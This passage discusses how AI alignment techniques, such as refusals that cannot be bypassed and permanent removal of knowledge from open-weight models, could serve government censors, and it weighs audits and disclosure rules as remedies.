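This concern differs from the worry about capability acceleration, which is that a safety method will make AI more powerful, or bring powerful AI sooner, whoever controls it. Here the harm is censorship, which arises when an alignment method works as intended for someone with bad aims. Censorship requires no gain in capability, so it would remain a problem even if capability progress stopped. A technique that made refusals impossible to bypass could have no effect on general capability, and so pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, while giving a censor what he wanted.

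The examples are good evidence that censors use alignment methods, but weaker evidence that recent alignment research has made censorship worse. Hidden instructions and lists of forbidden words are simple tools, and a government can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. New research would matter more if it let a censor remove a whole viewpoint, which is hard to do with a list of words.

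Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because people also need protection from dangerous models. They recommend outside audits, competition between many models and better tests for political bias and suppressed information. Some of these remedies conflict with secrecy. Withholding a method might slow capability researchers who would otherwise copy it, but auditors need to know how developers align their models to detect suppressed information.

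Whether a research result is withheld can depend on what a disclosure rule covers. One of the Singapore priorities is to find methods that permanently remove dangerous knowledge from models anyone can download, so that users can't train it back in. A government could use such a method to publish a model that nobody could teach about a forbidden period of history. Conjecture's policy would give the company no reason to keep the method secret, because the policy covers only information that advances capability.
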